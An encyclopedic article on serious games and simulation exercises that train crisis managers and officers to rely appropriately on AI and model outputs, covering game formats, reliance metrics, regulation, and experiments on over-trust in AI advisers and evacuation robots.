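# Serious games and simulation for training people to use AI-assisted risk analysis in a crisis

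## What these games are and whom they train

Serious games and simulation exercises let people practise for an emergency. Players take on roles, receive news of an unfolding event, decide what to do and then face the results. When making such decisions, emergency managers, officers and officials increasingly consult a computer model's output, such as a storm forecast, a damage estimate or a recommendation from an AI system. Their training therefore has to cover how much to rely on the model as well as how to respond to the emergency.

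In *The Hurricane Decision Simulator*, Regnier and MacKenzie (2018) asked a class of engineering students to decide what the commander of the US Marine Forces Reserve, headquartered in New Orleans, should do as a tropical cyclone approaches. The storm is 58 hours from landfall, and the forecast gives a 77% chance of winds above 39 mph and a 31% chance of hurricane-strength winds, above 74 mph. The command's timeline sets the choice between evacuating and sheltering in place at 60 hours before the winds arrive, so the decision is already due. An evacuation costs $300,000 a day and lasts one to two weeks. The students could evacuate, shelter or do neither for now.

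Every option can turn out badly. Evacuating would cost $2.1 million to $4.2 million, interrupt normal work for a long time and carry some risk of deaths on the road, with a 69% chance that no hurricane-force wind comes. On money alone, it is worthwhile if the loss it would prevent is greater than its cost divided by the 31% chance of needing it, or roughly $7 million to $14 million. But part of the loss is lives, and the 31% will have changed by the next forecast in six hours. If the unit waits for that forecast, the city and the state will start their own evacuations in the meantime. MacKenzie and Regnier (2015), in *A Hurricane Decision Simulator for the U.S. Marine Corps Reserve Forces*, estimate that a unit leaving 30 to 40 hours before landfall would get stuck in traffic and might reach its alternate headquarters in Texas a day or more late.

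People rarely get to learn this on the job. By MacKenzie and Regnier's figures, a hurricane of category 3 or above, the usual threshold for evacuating New Orleans, makes landfall there about once every 19 years, so most officers posted to the city will never face one. Feedback comes days after the decision, when newer forecasts have replaced the one the commander acted on, and it covers only the option the commander took. It is also noisy. If the forecasts are sound, a commander who evacuates whenever the chance of hurricane-force wind is 31% will see no such wind about seven times in ten. Those evacuations were defensible, but the commander may wrongly conclude each time that staying would have been right.

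A simulator gets around the rarity, since a player can work through a storm in about ten minutes and then start another, but it's less clear that it gets around the noise. *Failing to learn from experience about catastrophes* (Meyer, 2012) reports two controlled experiments in which people with money at stake could learn, period by period, how much to invest in protection against hurricanes. Their investments showed a short-term forgetting effect, as one would expect if people simply repeat whatever has just paid off. Repetition alone may therefore teach bad habits faster, which is one reason to follow play with a debriefing, a structured discussion in which players work out what happened and why.

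### Types of game and exercise

A serious game has rules, roles and decisions, and its main purpose is training, teaching or research. In a simulation exercise, people rehearse an emergency by acting as they would in the real event, with or without game rules. The two overlap, and people use the terms loosely. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), lists games as one type of discussion-based exercise.

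In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a simulated emergency without any real-time operations. The scenario may stay fixed, or a facilitator may change it during the discussion by handing out injects. An inject is a message or event, such as a phone call, an email or a mock news report, that the organisers give the players, usually to provoke a particular response. According to the World Health Organization's manual on simulation exercises (WHO, 2017), the tabletop is the only exercise type in the manual that an organisation can run before it has a response plan.

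In a functional exercise, staff carry out their real tasks against a simulated clock, which the organisers often compress, while a control team plays the outside world and works through a timed list of injects. Vehicles and crews stay where they are in a functional exercise but move in a full-scale one, which can be very large. The US Navy set aside two weeks in April 2026 for its annual hurricane exercise, with commands at sea and ashore, according to Seapower's *HURREX 2026* (2026).

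A wargame is a scenario-based model of conflict in which the players' decisions change the course of events. Adjudication is the process of deciding what happens when players act. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) distinguishes free adjudication, where umpires use their professional judgement, from rigid adjudication, where they apply fixed rules and data. In semi-rigid adjudication, umpires apply the rules but can overrule the result. Computers tend to make adjudication more rigid. The Naval Postgraduate School observes that people now usually assume software holds a wargame's rules, although a human umpire can still apply them.

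Matrix games need no computer model. A player proposes an action, states its intended result and gives reasons why it will work. The others add reasons for or against, and an umpire weighs the arguments, sets the odds and rolls dice to decide whether the action succeeds. *Serious games for serious crises* (Smith, Sears and colleagues, 2020) describes a matrix game that Canada's foreign and defence ministries held in March 2019. Eighteen people, fifteen of them from the two ministries, formed six teams representing three states, a global health organisation, a medical charity and a wealthy foundation. They dealt with an influenza outbreak over four rounds, each opening with news updates on a screen. An action that the umpire thought likely to succeed might need a four or more on two dice, which has a chance of about 92%, while an unlikely one might need a nine or more, a chance of about 28%.

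After the game, the Canadian players talked mostly about co-operation. The rules didn't require them to read a forecast or decide whether to believe one, because the umpire judged the odds. A matrix game can train reliance on a model only if the organisers write a model's output into the injects. The same is true of Pyrotown, a wildfire role-play described in *Complex Risk-Based Decision-Making using Serious Games in Wildland Fire Management* (Flores and Stoof, 2026). It takes an afternoon and needs printed maps, role sheets and groups of five to seven people. The game leader interrupts the planning with two sudden fires.

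| Form | Cost | Realism | Part a computer model plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Low: a room, a facilitator and a scenario | Good for policy questions, with little time pressure | None needed; a forecast can arrive as an inject |
| Matrix game | Low, but it depends on an experienced umpire | Good for bargaining and surprise, rough on physical detail | None; argument and dice settle outcomes |
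| Functional exercise | Higher: a control team, role-players and a long list of injects | High for staff work, with no movement in the field | Optional; staff can use the tools they have at work |
| Computer-run game | High to build, cheap to repeat | As good as the model behind it | Settles outcomes, and can also generate the forecasts that players see |

### History

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for a game of tactical manoeuvres called Kriegsspiel. The chief of the general staff saw a demonstration in 1824 and introduced the game to the army, and other countries copied it. One of the UK Ministry of Defence's historical cases is a game that overturned an official estimate. In 1905 Major General Grierson spent five months gaming a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had planned to carry the British army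 across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days.

Military wargaming declined after the Second World War, partly because operations research, the mathematical analysis of military problems, seemed so successful. By 1990 US Army analysts had computer simulations that cost millions of dollars, but on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the US Joint Staff turned to the game designer Mark Herman. It asked him at ten in the morning for a wargame of the crisis, and by three in the afternoon he was running one adapted from his commercial board game. The term "serious game" came into use in the 1970s. Civilian agencies also built up their own exercise programmes. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, WHO and other health bodies promoted exercises to check whether countries without cases could handle an imported one.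 The Marines in New Orleans began training on a computer-based hurricane simulator in late 2015, and almost 200 people had used it by 2018.

The trainees vary in role and experience. The Marines who used the simulator belonged to the crisis action and relocation teams. Pyrotown's players include graduate students with no fire experience and US Forest Service managers with a great deal of it. Some training is for the people who issue forecasts. Russell, Payne and Ross-Lazarov (2025), in *Experiential Learning*, describe a course in which weather forecasters practise explaining the likely impacts of a simulated hurricane. The organisers all want transfer, meaning that people use what they learned in a different task or in real work. Evidence of transfer is much harder to get than evidence that players liked the game. Smith and colleagues, for example, relied on their own observations and a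 survey they sent three days after play.

### What AI-assisted risk analysis covers

A risk model is a computer model that turns data about a hazard into probabilities, forecasts or estimates of damage. The oldest kind in everyday use is the physical forecast, which simulates the atmosphere, a river or a fire front. Statistical risk scores give each district or building a number, such as its chance of flooding this week. Learned recommenders use patterns in past or simulated cases to propose an action, such as which three districts to evacuate first. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can summarise situation reports, answer questions in ordinary prose and give a probability when asked. In a game, an AI adviser is anything that recommends an action or a judgement to the players, whether it is a trained model or a script that the organisers wrote.

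These outputs differ in how much they leave the reader to decide. Given a 31% chance of hurricane-force wind, the commander still has to weigh money against lives. The advice "evacuate now" already includes some weighing of that kind, which the commander may not be able to see.

AI systems now forecast well enough that ignoring them means losing useful information. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another benchmark,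 which compares AI models with people who have outstanding forecasting records.

The Metaculus contest asks about things like quarterly car deliveries and stock-market filings, so it isn't evidence about storm tracks or flood depths. The choice of system also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots did about 12 points worse than the professionals. Still, most emergency managers are not professional forecasters. One who dismisses a leading system's estimate out of habit is probably replacing it with a worse one, and if the estimate was a warning, the people who needed it suffer the consequences.

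### Games about AI and games that use it

In many recent exercises with AI in the title, AI is the disaster. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI companies have been rehearsing for "the day after" an AI catastrophe. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI among them and describes a cyberattack that takes down banking or the internet as the most likely scenario. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered a tabletop exercise in July in which members of the US Congress played through simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

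Those players have to respond to something that an AI system did or made possible. In the training covered here, the players themselves use an AI system or another risk model, and at some point they have to follow its output, adjust it or reject it. The hazard can be anything. A game about an AI-enabled cyberattack would qualify if the players had to decide whether to act on a model's estimate of which power station would fail next.

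### Trust, reliance and their errors

The terms for what players do with a model's output are easy to confuse. The example of a fire chief who has a model of how a wildfire will spread illustrates most of them.

- Trust is what a person believes about how reliable a model is. The chief thinks the spread model usually gets the direction right.
- Reliance is what a person does with the output: follow it, adjust it or reject it. The chief sends crews to the valley where the model puts the fire by evening.
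- Over-reliance is following a model's output when it is wrong. The model has an old wind reading, the fire is heading for the ridge, and the crews go to the valley anyway. The matching belief, that the model is more reliable than it is, is over-trust.
- Under-reliance is rejecting a model's output when it is right. The fire really is heading for the valley, and the chief tells the residents to stay at home.
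- Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. It leads to errors of commission, such as closing a bridge on a false flood alert with a normal river gauge in plain view, and to errors of omission, such as never looking at the gauge because no alert has sounded.
- Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when one knows it to be better than the alternative. An official sees a model miss one storm and goes back to her own guesses, although she knows that its record beats hers.

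A commander's trust in a forecast may not match their reliance on it. They may doubt the forecast and still follow it because nothing better is available, or believe it but not act on it because the evacuation budget has run out.

When the output is a probability, it also takes many cases to show whether the percentages are sound. If the forecast is a 31% chance of hurricane-force wind and the wind never comes, the forecast was not wrong, and a commander who evacuated did not over-rely on it. Forecasters call probabilities calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so about 30% of all events forecast at 30% should happen.

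## Defining and measuring good use of a model's advice

Organisers who want to train people to use a model well need a goal that they can see players meet or miss. Changing how much players trust the model does not work as a goal, even if officials have been ignoring good forecasts or following bad ones. A player who simply trusts a model more will follow more of its bad advice along with the good.

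In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. If so, trusting the system more would have saved the passengers. By contrast, a fire chief who sends crews to the wrong valley because the model has an old wind reading has trusted the model too much.

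Whether people would do better by taking more or less of a model's advice depends partly on how good the model is compared with them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, in which people judged things like skin lesions, videos and hotel reviews with or without an AI system's advice. The AI was right 87% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, while people on their own were right 51% of the time. Those people would have done better by taking more advice, even if they were poor at telling good advice from bad. People scored 88% at deciding whether book reviews were positive or negative, and the AI scored 84%. In that task, people were already about as ready to accept advice as to reject it, but they lacked the ability to tell which advice was good.

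A model's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how often a player should defer to it. Across the ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time, but only about 62% when it disagreed with a person's own judgement. People had reached many of its correct answers on their own.

### Why trust ratings are not enough

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers on matching people's trust to what a system can do. The most common method was to compare trust ratings of a reliable system with ratings of an unreliable one, and to take a higher rating for the reliable system as a sign that trust was well matched. But people can rank two systems correctly and still overestimate both.

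Trust ratings can also differ from what people do. A commander may doubt a forecast but follow it because nothing better is available. And a high rating may have little to do with the system's accuracy. In their review of 22 experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, whether or not it is correct.

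Reliance is also an imperfect measure of trust. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which participants searched images for dangerous vehicles, either checking each image themselves or handing it to an automated aid. They earned credit for both speed and accuracy. The researchers calculated the ideal number of images to hand over, so that handing over 18 could count as over-trust and handing over 10 as under-trust. But Wischnewski and colleagues note that people may hand over more images just to reduce their workload. An emergency manager with a deadline in twenty minutes might likewise rely on a model they don't much believe.

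A game can record both how much players trust a machine and how much they rely on it. In *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025), a player and a robot called Otto sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt. The player can change Otto's share of the work at any time, and every 20 pieces the belt stops and the player reports how much they trust Otto. Otto can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of pieces in time, depending on the round, so the researchers can compare trust, reliance and capability on similar scales. Players don't necessarily do best when the three match, because the belt runs at a speed where each player can sort 80% of the pieces alone and may not need much help even from a capable robot.

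In training, the trust rating is worth keeping for discussion afterwards. The score should be based on how much trainees relied on the advice, taking into account whether the advice was good.

### The two-by-two table

Good use of advice means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. That gives four possible outcomes:

| | Player follows the advice | Player rejects the advice |
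|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

To fill in the table, the game has to record the player's own judgement before the player sees the advice. The player studies the situation and records a decision, for example that residents of District 4 can stay. The AI adviser then recommends evacuating District 4, and the player either confirms or revises the original decision. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this kind of sequence, and Kahn and colleagues used one with the same table to score cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point.

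The player's first judgement matters because it shows where the player and the adviser disagreed, and only those cases show whether the player follows the advice. If the player had already decided to evacuate District 4 and the adviser recommends the same, the organisers can't tell whether the player would have followed that recommendation after deciding otherwise.

The table doesn't record motives. A player who rejects right advice may be averse to algorithms or just confident in their own answer.

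Deciding which advice was right is harder. If organisers score the advice by how the simulated storm turned out, they reward luck. They need to decide what counts as right before play, for example by planting an identifiable fault such as the old wind reading, or by having specialists agree on which recommendation the available information supports. They have little research to draw on. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had mostly tested these measures on tasks with a fixed right answer, which generative AI output often lacks.

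### Rates and denominators

Suppose a group of players makes 330 decisions, each between two options, and at first disagrees with the adviser in 110 of them. The advice is wrong in 50 of the disagreements, and players switch to it in 15 of those. The advice is right in the other 60, and players switch to it in 36.

- **Over-reliance rate** = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice = 15 ÷ 50 = 30%
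- **Under-reliance rate** = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice = 24 ÷ 60 = 40%

Some researchers report the complements of these rates. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju use relative AI reliance, the share of right advice that players switched to (36 ÷ 60 = 60%), and relative self-reliance, the share of wrong-advice cases in which players kept their own right answer (35 ÷ 50 = 70%). They also use the switch fraction, the number of switches divided by the number of disagreements (51 ÷ 110 = 46%). The switch fraction is easy to compute, but it can't distinguish good use from bad. Players who switched more or less at random, in 23 of the 50 wrong cases and 28 of the 60 right ones, would also score 46%, but they would finish with 55 right answers instead of the 71 in the example.

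The rates above count only advice that contradicted the player. Other researchers divide by something else, and the result can change enormously. Suppose that in the 220 decisions where player and adviser agreed, both were wrong 20 times. The same play then gives four different figures for over-reliance:

| Divided by | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice that contradicted the player | 15 ÷ 50 | 30% |
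| All wrong advice, counting prior agreement with it as following | (15 + 20) ÷ 70 | 50% |
| All disagreements | 15 ÷ 110 | 14% |
| All decisions | 15 ÷ 330 | 5% |

The formula that Raees and Papangelis give for over-reliance uses all disagreements as its denominator. Kahn and colleagues report that West Point cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, but their statistical model of wrong-advice trials alone puts the rate at 8.3%. An over-reliance rate means little without its denominator, and organisers comparing two courses should check that both rates use the same one.

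Some decisions are numbers, such as how high a river will rise. For these, researchers use the weight of advice:

**Weight of advice** = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |advice − initial estimate|

If a player expects a peak of 4.0 metres, the model forecasts 5.0 and the player revises to 4.3, the weight is 0.3 ÷ 1.0 = 0.3. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down.) Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. A player who moved away from the advice, to 3.7 metres, would also score 0.3, because the formula uses only the size of the revision, not its direction. A high weight is good only if the advice was good, so organisers should average the weights separately for accurate and inaccurate forecasts. When the advice equals the player's initial estimate, the formula divides by zero, so organisers have to leave that case out.

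### Discrimination and bias

A player's over-reliance rate can fall because they have learned to recognise bad advice or because they have stopped following the model's advice altogether. Signal detection theory, a standard method for scoring how well people tell signals from noise, can distinguish these two causes. Berger and colleagues apply it to cases where the person and the adviser disagree, counting a hit when the person follows right advice and a false alarm when they follow wrong advice. In the example, the hit rate H is 0.60 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.30.

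The formulas use a function z, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 0.5 gives a z of zero, larger proportions give positive values, and smaller ones give negative values.

- **Discrimination**: d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.78
- **Bias**: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ × (0.253 − 0.524) = 0.14

Discrimination measures how well players tell right advice from wrong. Bias (c) measures how readily they accept advice in general. A positive c, as here, means they lean towards rejecting it, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting it.

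A player who always switches has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, and one who never switches has 0% for both. Neither is telling good advice from bad, so both have a discrimination of zero. However, d′ can't be calculated directly from these rates, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction, which adds a half to each count and one to each total. The player who always switches then has rates of 60.5 ÷ 61 and 50.5 ÷ 51, and a d′ of 0.07. The player who never switches has a d′ of −0.07. These values differ from zero only because the totals, 60 and 50, are unequal. The two players' biases are far apart, at −2.37 and 2.37. If the organisers had tracked only over-reliance, the player who never switches would have had a perfect score.

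In the same example, changing trust alone would achieve little. With discrimination fixed at 0.78, the best possible bias would raise the number of right answers in the 110 disagreements from 71 to about 72. Doubling discrimination, with a neutral bias, would raise it to about 86. Real groups may be further from the best bias than the group in the example. Across their ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people adopted right advice that contradicted them in 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which indicate weak discrimination and a strong tendency to keep one's own answer.

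The best bias isn't always zero, because it depends on how often the advice is wrong and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for someone who checks the statements in an AI-assisted text, such as a language model's summary of situation reports. Here a hit is an error caught, and a false alarm is a true statement needlessly changed:

β\* = [P(true) ÷ P(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) ÷ (V_H + C_M)]

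V_CR is the value of leaving a true statement alone, C_FA is the cost of wrongly changing one, V_H is the value of catching an error, and C_M is the cost of missing one. The result, β\*, is the strength of evidence the checker should require before making a correction. If one statement in ten is false and both kinds of mistake matter equally, β\* is 9, so the checker should correct a statement only when the evidence is at least nine times likelier if the statement is false than if it is true. If missing an error matters nine times as much, perhaps because the statement concerns whether a bridge is open, β\* falls to 1 and the checker should act on much weaker evidence. On this view, a checker who over-relies on the model requires more evidence than β\* before correcting it, and one who is reflexively suspicious requires less.

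### What the sequence misses

In the judge, see, revise sequence the player always gets advice on the decision in hand, so errors of omission never show up. Kahn and colleagues could not measure these in their experiment for that reason. A game can, if the organisers plant hazards that the aid doesn't flag, such as a levee with a rising gauge and no alert, and count how many players miss them:

**Omission rate** = unflagged hazards missed ÷ all unflagged hazards

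People also miss hazards without an aid, so the number missed with one needs a comparison. If players with the aid miss 8 of the 20 hazards it didn't flag, and similar players without it miss 5 of the same 20, the aid may account for 3 of the 8 misses.

The sequence also requires players to decide before they see the advice, whereas in a real operations room the forecast is often already on display. Asking players to commit first may change their final decision, either because they have thought harder about the problem or because they don't like to back down. If organisers show the advice first to be more realistic, they have no initial judgement to compare with the final one and can't tell who switched.

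For datasets of this kind, Berger and colleagues estimated switching by comparing players who saw advice with a control group that made the same decisions without it. Suppose the adviser recommends evacuating a district. If 50% of the control group leave the residents where they are, but only 30% of the players who see the advice do, the difference is 20 percentage points. Dividing this by the 50% who would have had to change their minds to follow the advice gives an acceptance rate of 40%. Berger and colleagues calculated this rate for each case, separately for right and wrong advice, and then averaged the results. The method requires a comparable control group and can only describe groups, so an instructor can't use it to judge whether an individual officer follows too much bad advice.

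### Evidence from the game's log

An officer in a day-long exercise may make only a handful of decisions that involve the model, too few to give a reliable rate or d′. How she reached them can still be informative, and a computer-run game can record this without interrupting her. *Development of a Disaster Simulation Research & Training Platform*, by Dai and Gottron, describes a game from Carnegie Mellon University and the American Red Cross in which players distribute shelter, food and staff during a flood. The game logs players' decisions and changes in the simulated disaster in fine detail, and researchers can vary the AI agents' recommendations to see how people respond.

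Two players may both reject a false recommendation to close a bridge. One opens the river gauge, sees a normal level and types "gauge normal at 14:10". The other clicks "reject" after two seconds, as he has done with every recommendation so far. Both decisions count as correct rejections in the table, but only the first player has shown a skill that is likely to work again.

Three records are fairly easy to collect:

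- **Time spent checking.** The log gives the interval between the advice appearing and the decision. Two seconds is too short to have checked anything, but four minutes could be careful work, confusion or a telephone call.
- **Sources opened.** The log can show whether the player looked at a gauge, a second forecast or the age of the model's data before deciding. Opening a page is no proof of reading it.
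- **Reasons given.** The game can ask for one sentence with each decision. It should do so before revealing the result, or players will write reasons that fit what happened.

Neither more checking nor more trust is always better. A player who verifies every recommendation may miss the deadline for evacuating. A more useful measure compares the share of recommendations a player checked when the stakes were high or the model's data were old with the share they checked when the recommendations were routine. Logs of what players checked would also fill a gap in the research. According to Raees and Papangelis, experimenters have introduced various methods to make people engage with advice, but have barely measured how people engage with those methods.

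### What official texts require

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. As Kahn and colleagues quote it, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand the technology's capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements in context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

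Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, addresses similar issues for high-risk systems. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a high-risk system must be supplied to users in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

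These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

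Article 14 requires less of training than it may seem to. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, observes that the duty to enable awareness of this bias falls mainly on the companies that provide the systems, although a system's design and the setting in which people use it can both cause the bias. It also finds the duty hard to enforce. A single slide could perhaps make an agency's staff aware of automation bias without reducing how often they follow wrong advice.

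Neither passage sets a target score for trainees or explicitly mentions under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias. Both call for an understanding of what a system can and can't do, so they leave room for training against under-reliance. But an organiser who tests only for automation bias, because that is the term in the text, would pass a player who never switches to the model's advice.

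## Whether people over-trust models in simulated crises

Researchers have put people in simulated emergencies and military operations, given them bad advice from a machine and counted how often they followed it. The results vary widely. Officer cadets identifying aircraft followed less than a tenth of an AI's wrong advice, while everyone in the main part of an experiment with a staged fire followed a guide robot, although half of them had just watched it perform badly. Part of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted, and much of the rest probably comes from whether people could check the advice.

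### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues ran their West Point experiment in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. It took a median of 12 minutes and earned cadets bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. Each cadet had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape with a guide.

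The cadets first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, which the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could keep or change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice by eye. The main results therefore cover only the five easier rounds, where cadets could find the right answer by looking carefully at the guide.

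The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries that used the same task. Like the cadets, all 702 were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Right advice "rejected" | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
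| Wrong advice followed, according to the regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% is lower than the 8.3% because its denominator includes the trials with right advice. About half the advice was wrong, by chance, so the cadets saw roughly 258 wrong recommendations and followed 20, or about 8%. The public followed 143 of roughly 796, or about 18%. The regression, a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, used only the 870 trials with wrong advice across both groups, so its figures are nearly the same. Its margins of error are fairly wide (4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public), but they don't overlap. On either measure, the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often as the cadets.

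The rejection figures are much harder to interpret. If about 258 recommendations were right, 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten of them. That is implausible because the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so most would have had the right answer before the advice arrived. The count almost certainly includes cadets who were already right and kept their answer. If so, the 44% and 45% don't measure under-reliance, and they can't support the conclusion of Kahn and colleagues that both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. That conclusion may still be true, but testing it would require a count of the cases where right advice contradicted a cadet's first answer.

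### Whether training made the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, which at West Point includes lessons on AI, helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. People weren't randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students, and the cadets who took part had volunteered. The public sample also dates from 2022, three years before the cadets' survey, and people's experience of AI changed a good deal in between. The researchers reply that identifying an aircraft from its wings and tail requires no knowledge of technology. That is true, but such knowledge may still affect whether people believe an algorithm.

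The groups also differed in skill. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, about what they would have scored by guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. Skill at this task probably isn't the whole explanation, because a gap remains in the regression after adjusting for practice scores. The regression is also evidence against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets, since neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted whether people followed wrong advice.

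The two groups' average trust scores were almost identical, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1. But more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it described it as still in testing. This difference in description had little effect on the public.

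The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's experiment with 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants changed their answers in 23% of the decisions where they received advice. They did so about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and slightly less often if they had done well during practice.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know nothing about AI tend to avoid its advice, people who know a little take too much of it, and people who know a lot fall somewhere in between. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. Their data do follow this pattern, but they measured how often people changed their answers, whether the change made the answer better or worse. The data can therefore show how willing people are to take advice but can't show who takes too much.

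It also fits the cadets badly. By Horowitz and Kahn's reported coefficients, switching peaks at a score of about 0.42 on their index of AI background. The West Point cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index, which would put them close to the peak, yet they switched less than the public did. These two experiments don't show that a short course on AI will make officers worse before it makes them better, or that a longer one will make them as careful as the cadets.

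### A staged fire and simulated drone strikes

The best-known evidence of over-reliance in an emergency comes from an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described in the university's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* The 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. With some volunteers it went into the wrong room first and circled twice, and with several others it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

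Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing them towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports in its abstract that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, half of them after seeing it perform poorly. Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) quotes Robinette's count for all 42 participants: 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left through the marked exit. The volunteers questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the simulated fire, and even then some followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

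The main result is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it sounds. The robot had made its mistakes while looking for a conference room, and the exit it pointed to during the fire was real. The volunteers couldn't see where the fire was, and a guide robot might have had that information. They took a risk by following a machine with a poor record, but only those who headed for the blocked room were clearly following wrong advice.

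Earlier mistakes mattered more in a virtual version of the task. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports an online experiment in which a robot led participants through a simulated building. An emergency then broke out, and the robot offered to take them to an exit on the right. In some runs, participants also saw a crowd running to the left.

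| What participants had seen | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% |
| An earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% |
| No mistake, a crowd going the other way | 45% |
| An earlier mistake and a crowd going the other way | Under 12% |

These figures are for a robot that accompanied people all the way to the exit. When robots stayed in place and directed people to the next robot, only 27% followed, even with no earlier mistake and no crowd. So people did not obey the robots automatically, and other people's behavior influenced them more than the robot's record did. That could matter in an operations room, where an officer can see whether her colleagues are acting on the forecast.

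The highest rates of switching to an AI's answer come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which simulated drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded everyone beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

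The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants didn't know that its opinions were random, and they never found out whether their own answers were right. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time in the first experiment, with 135 participants, and 67.3% of the time in the second, with 423. In the first experiment, 72.1% of people's initial answers were right, but only 53.8% of their final answers were right when the robot had disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

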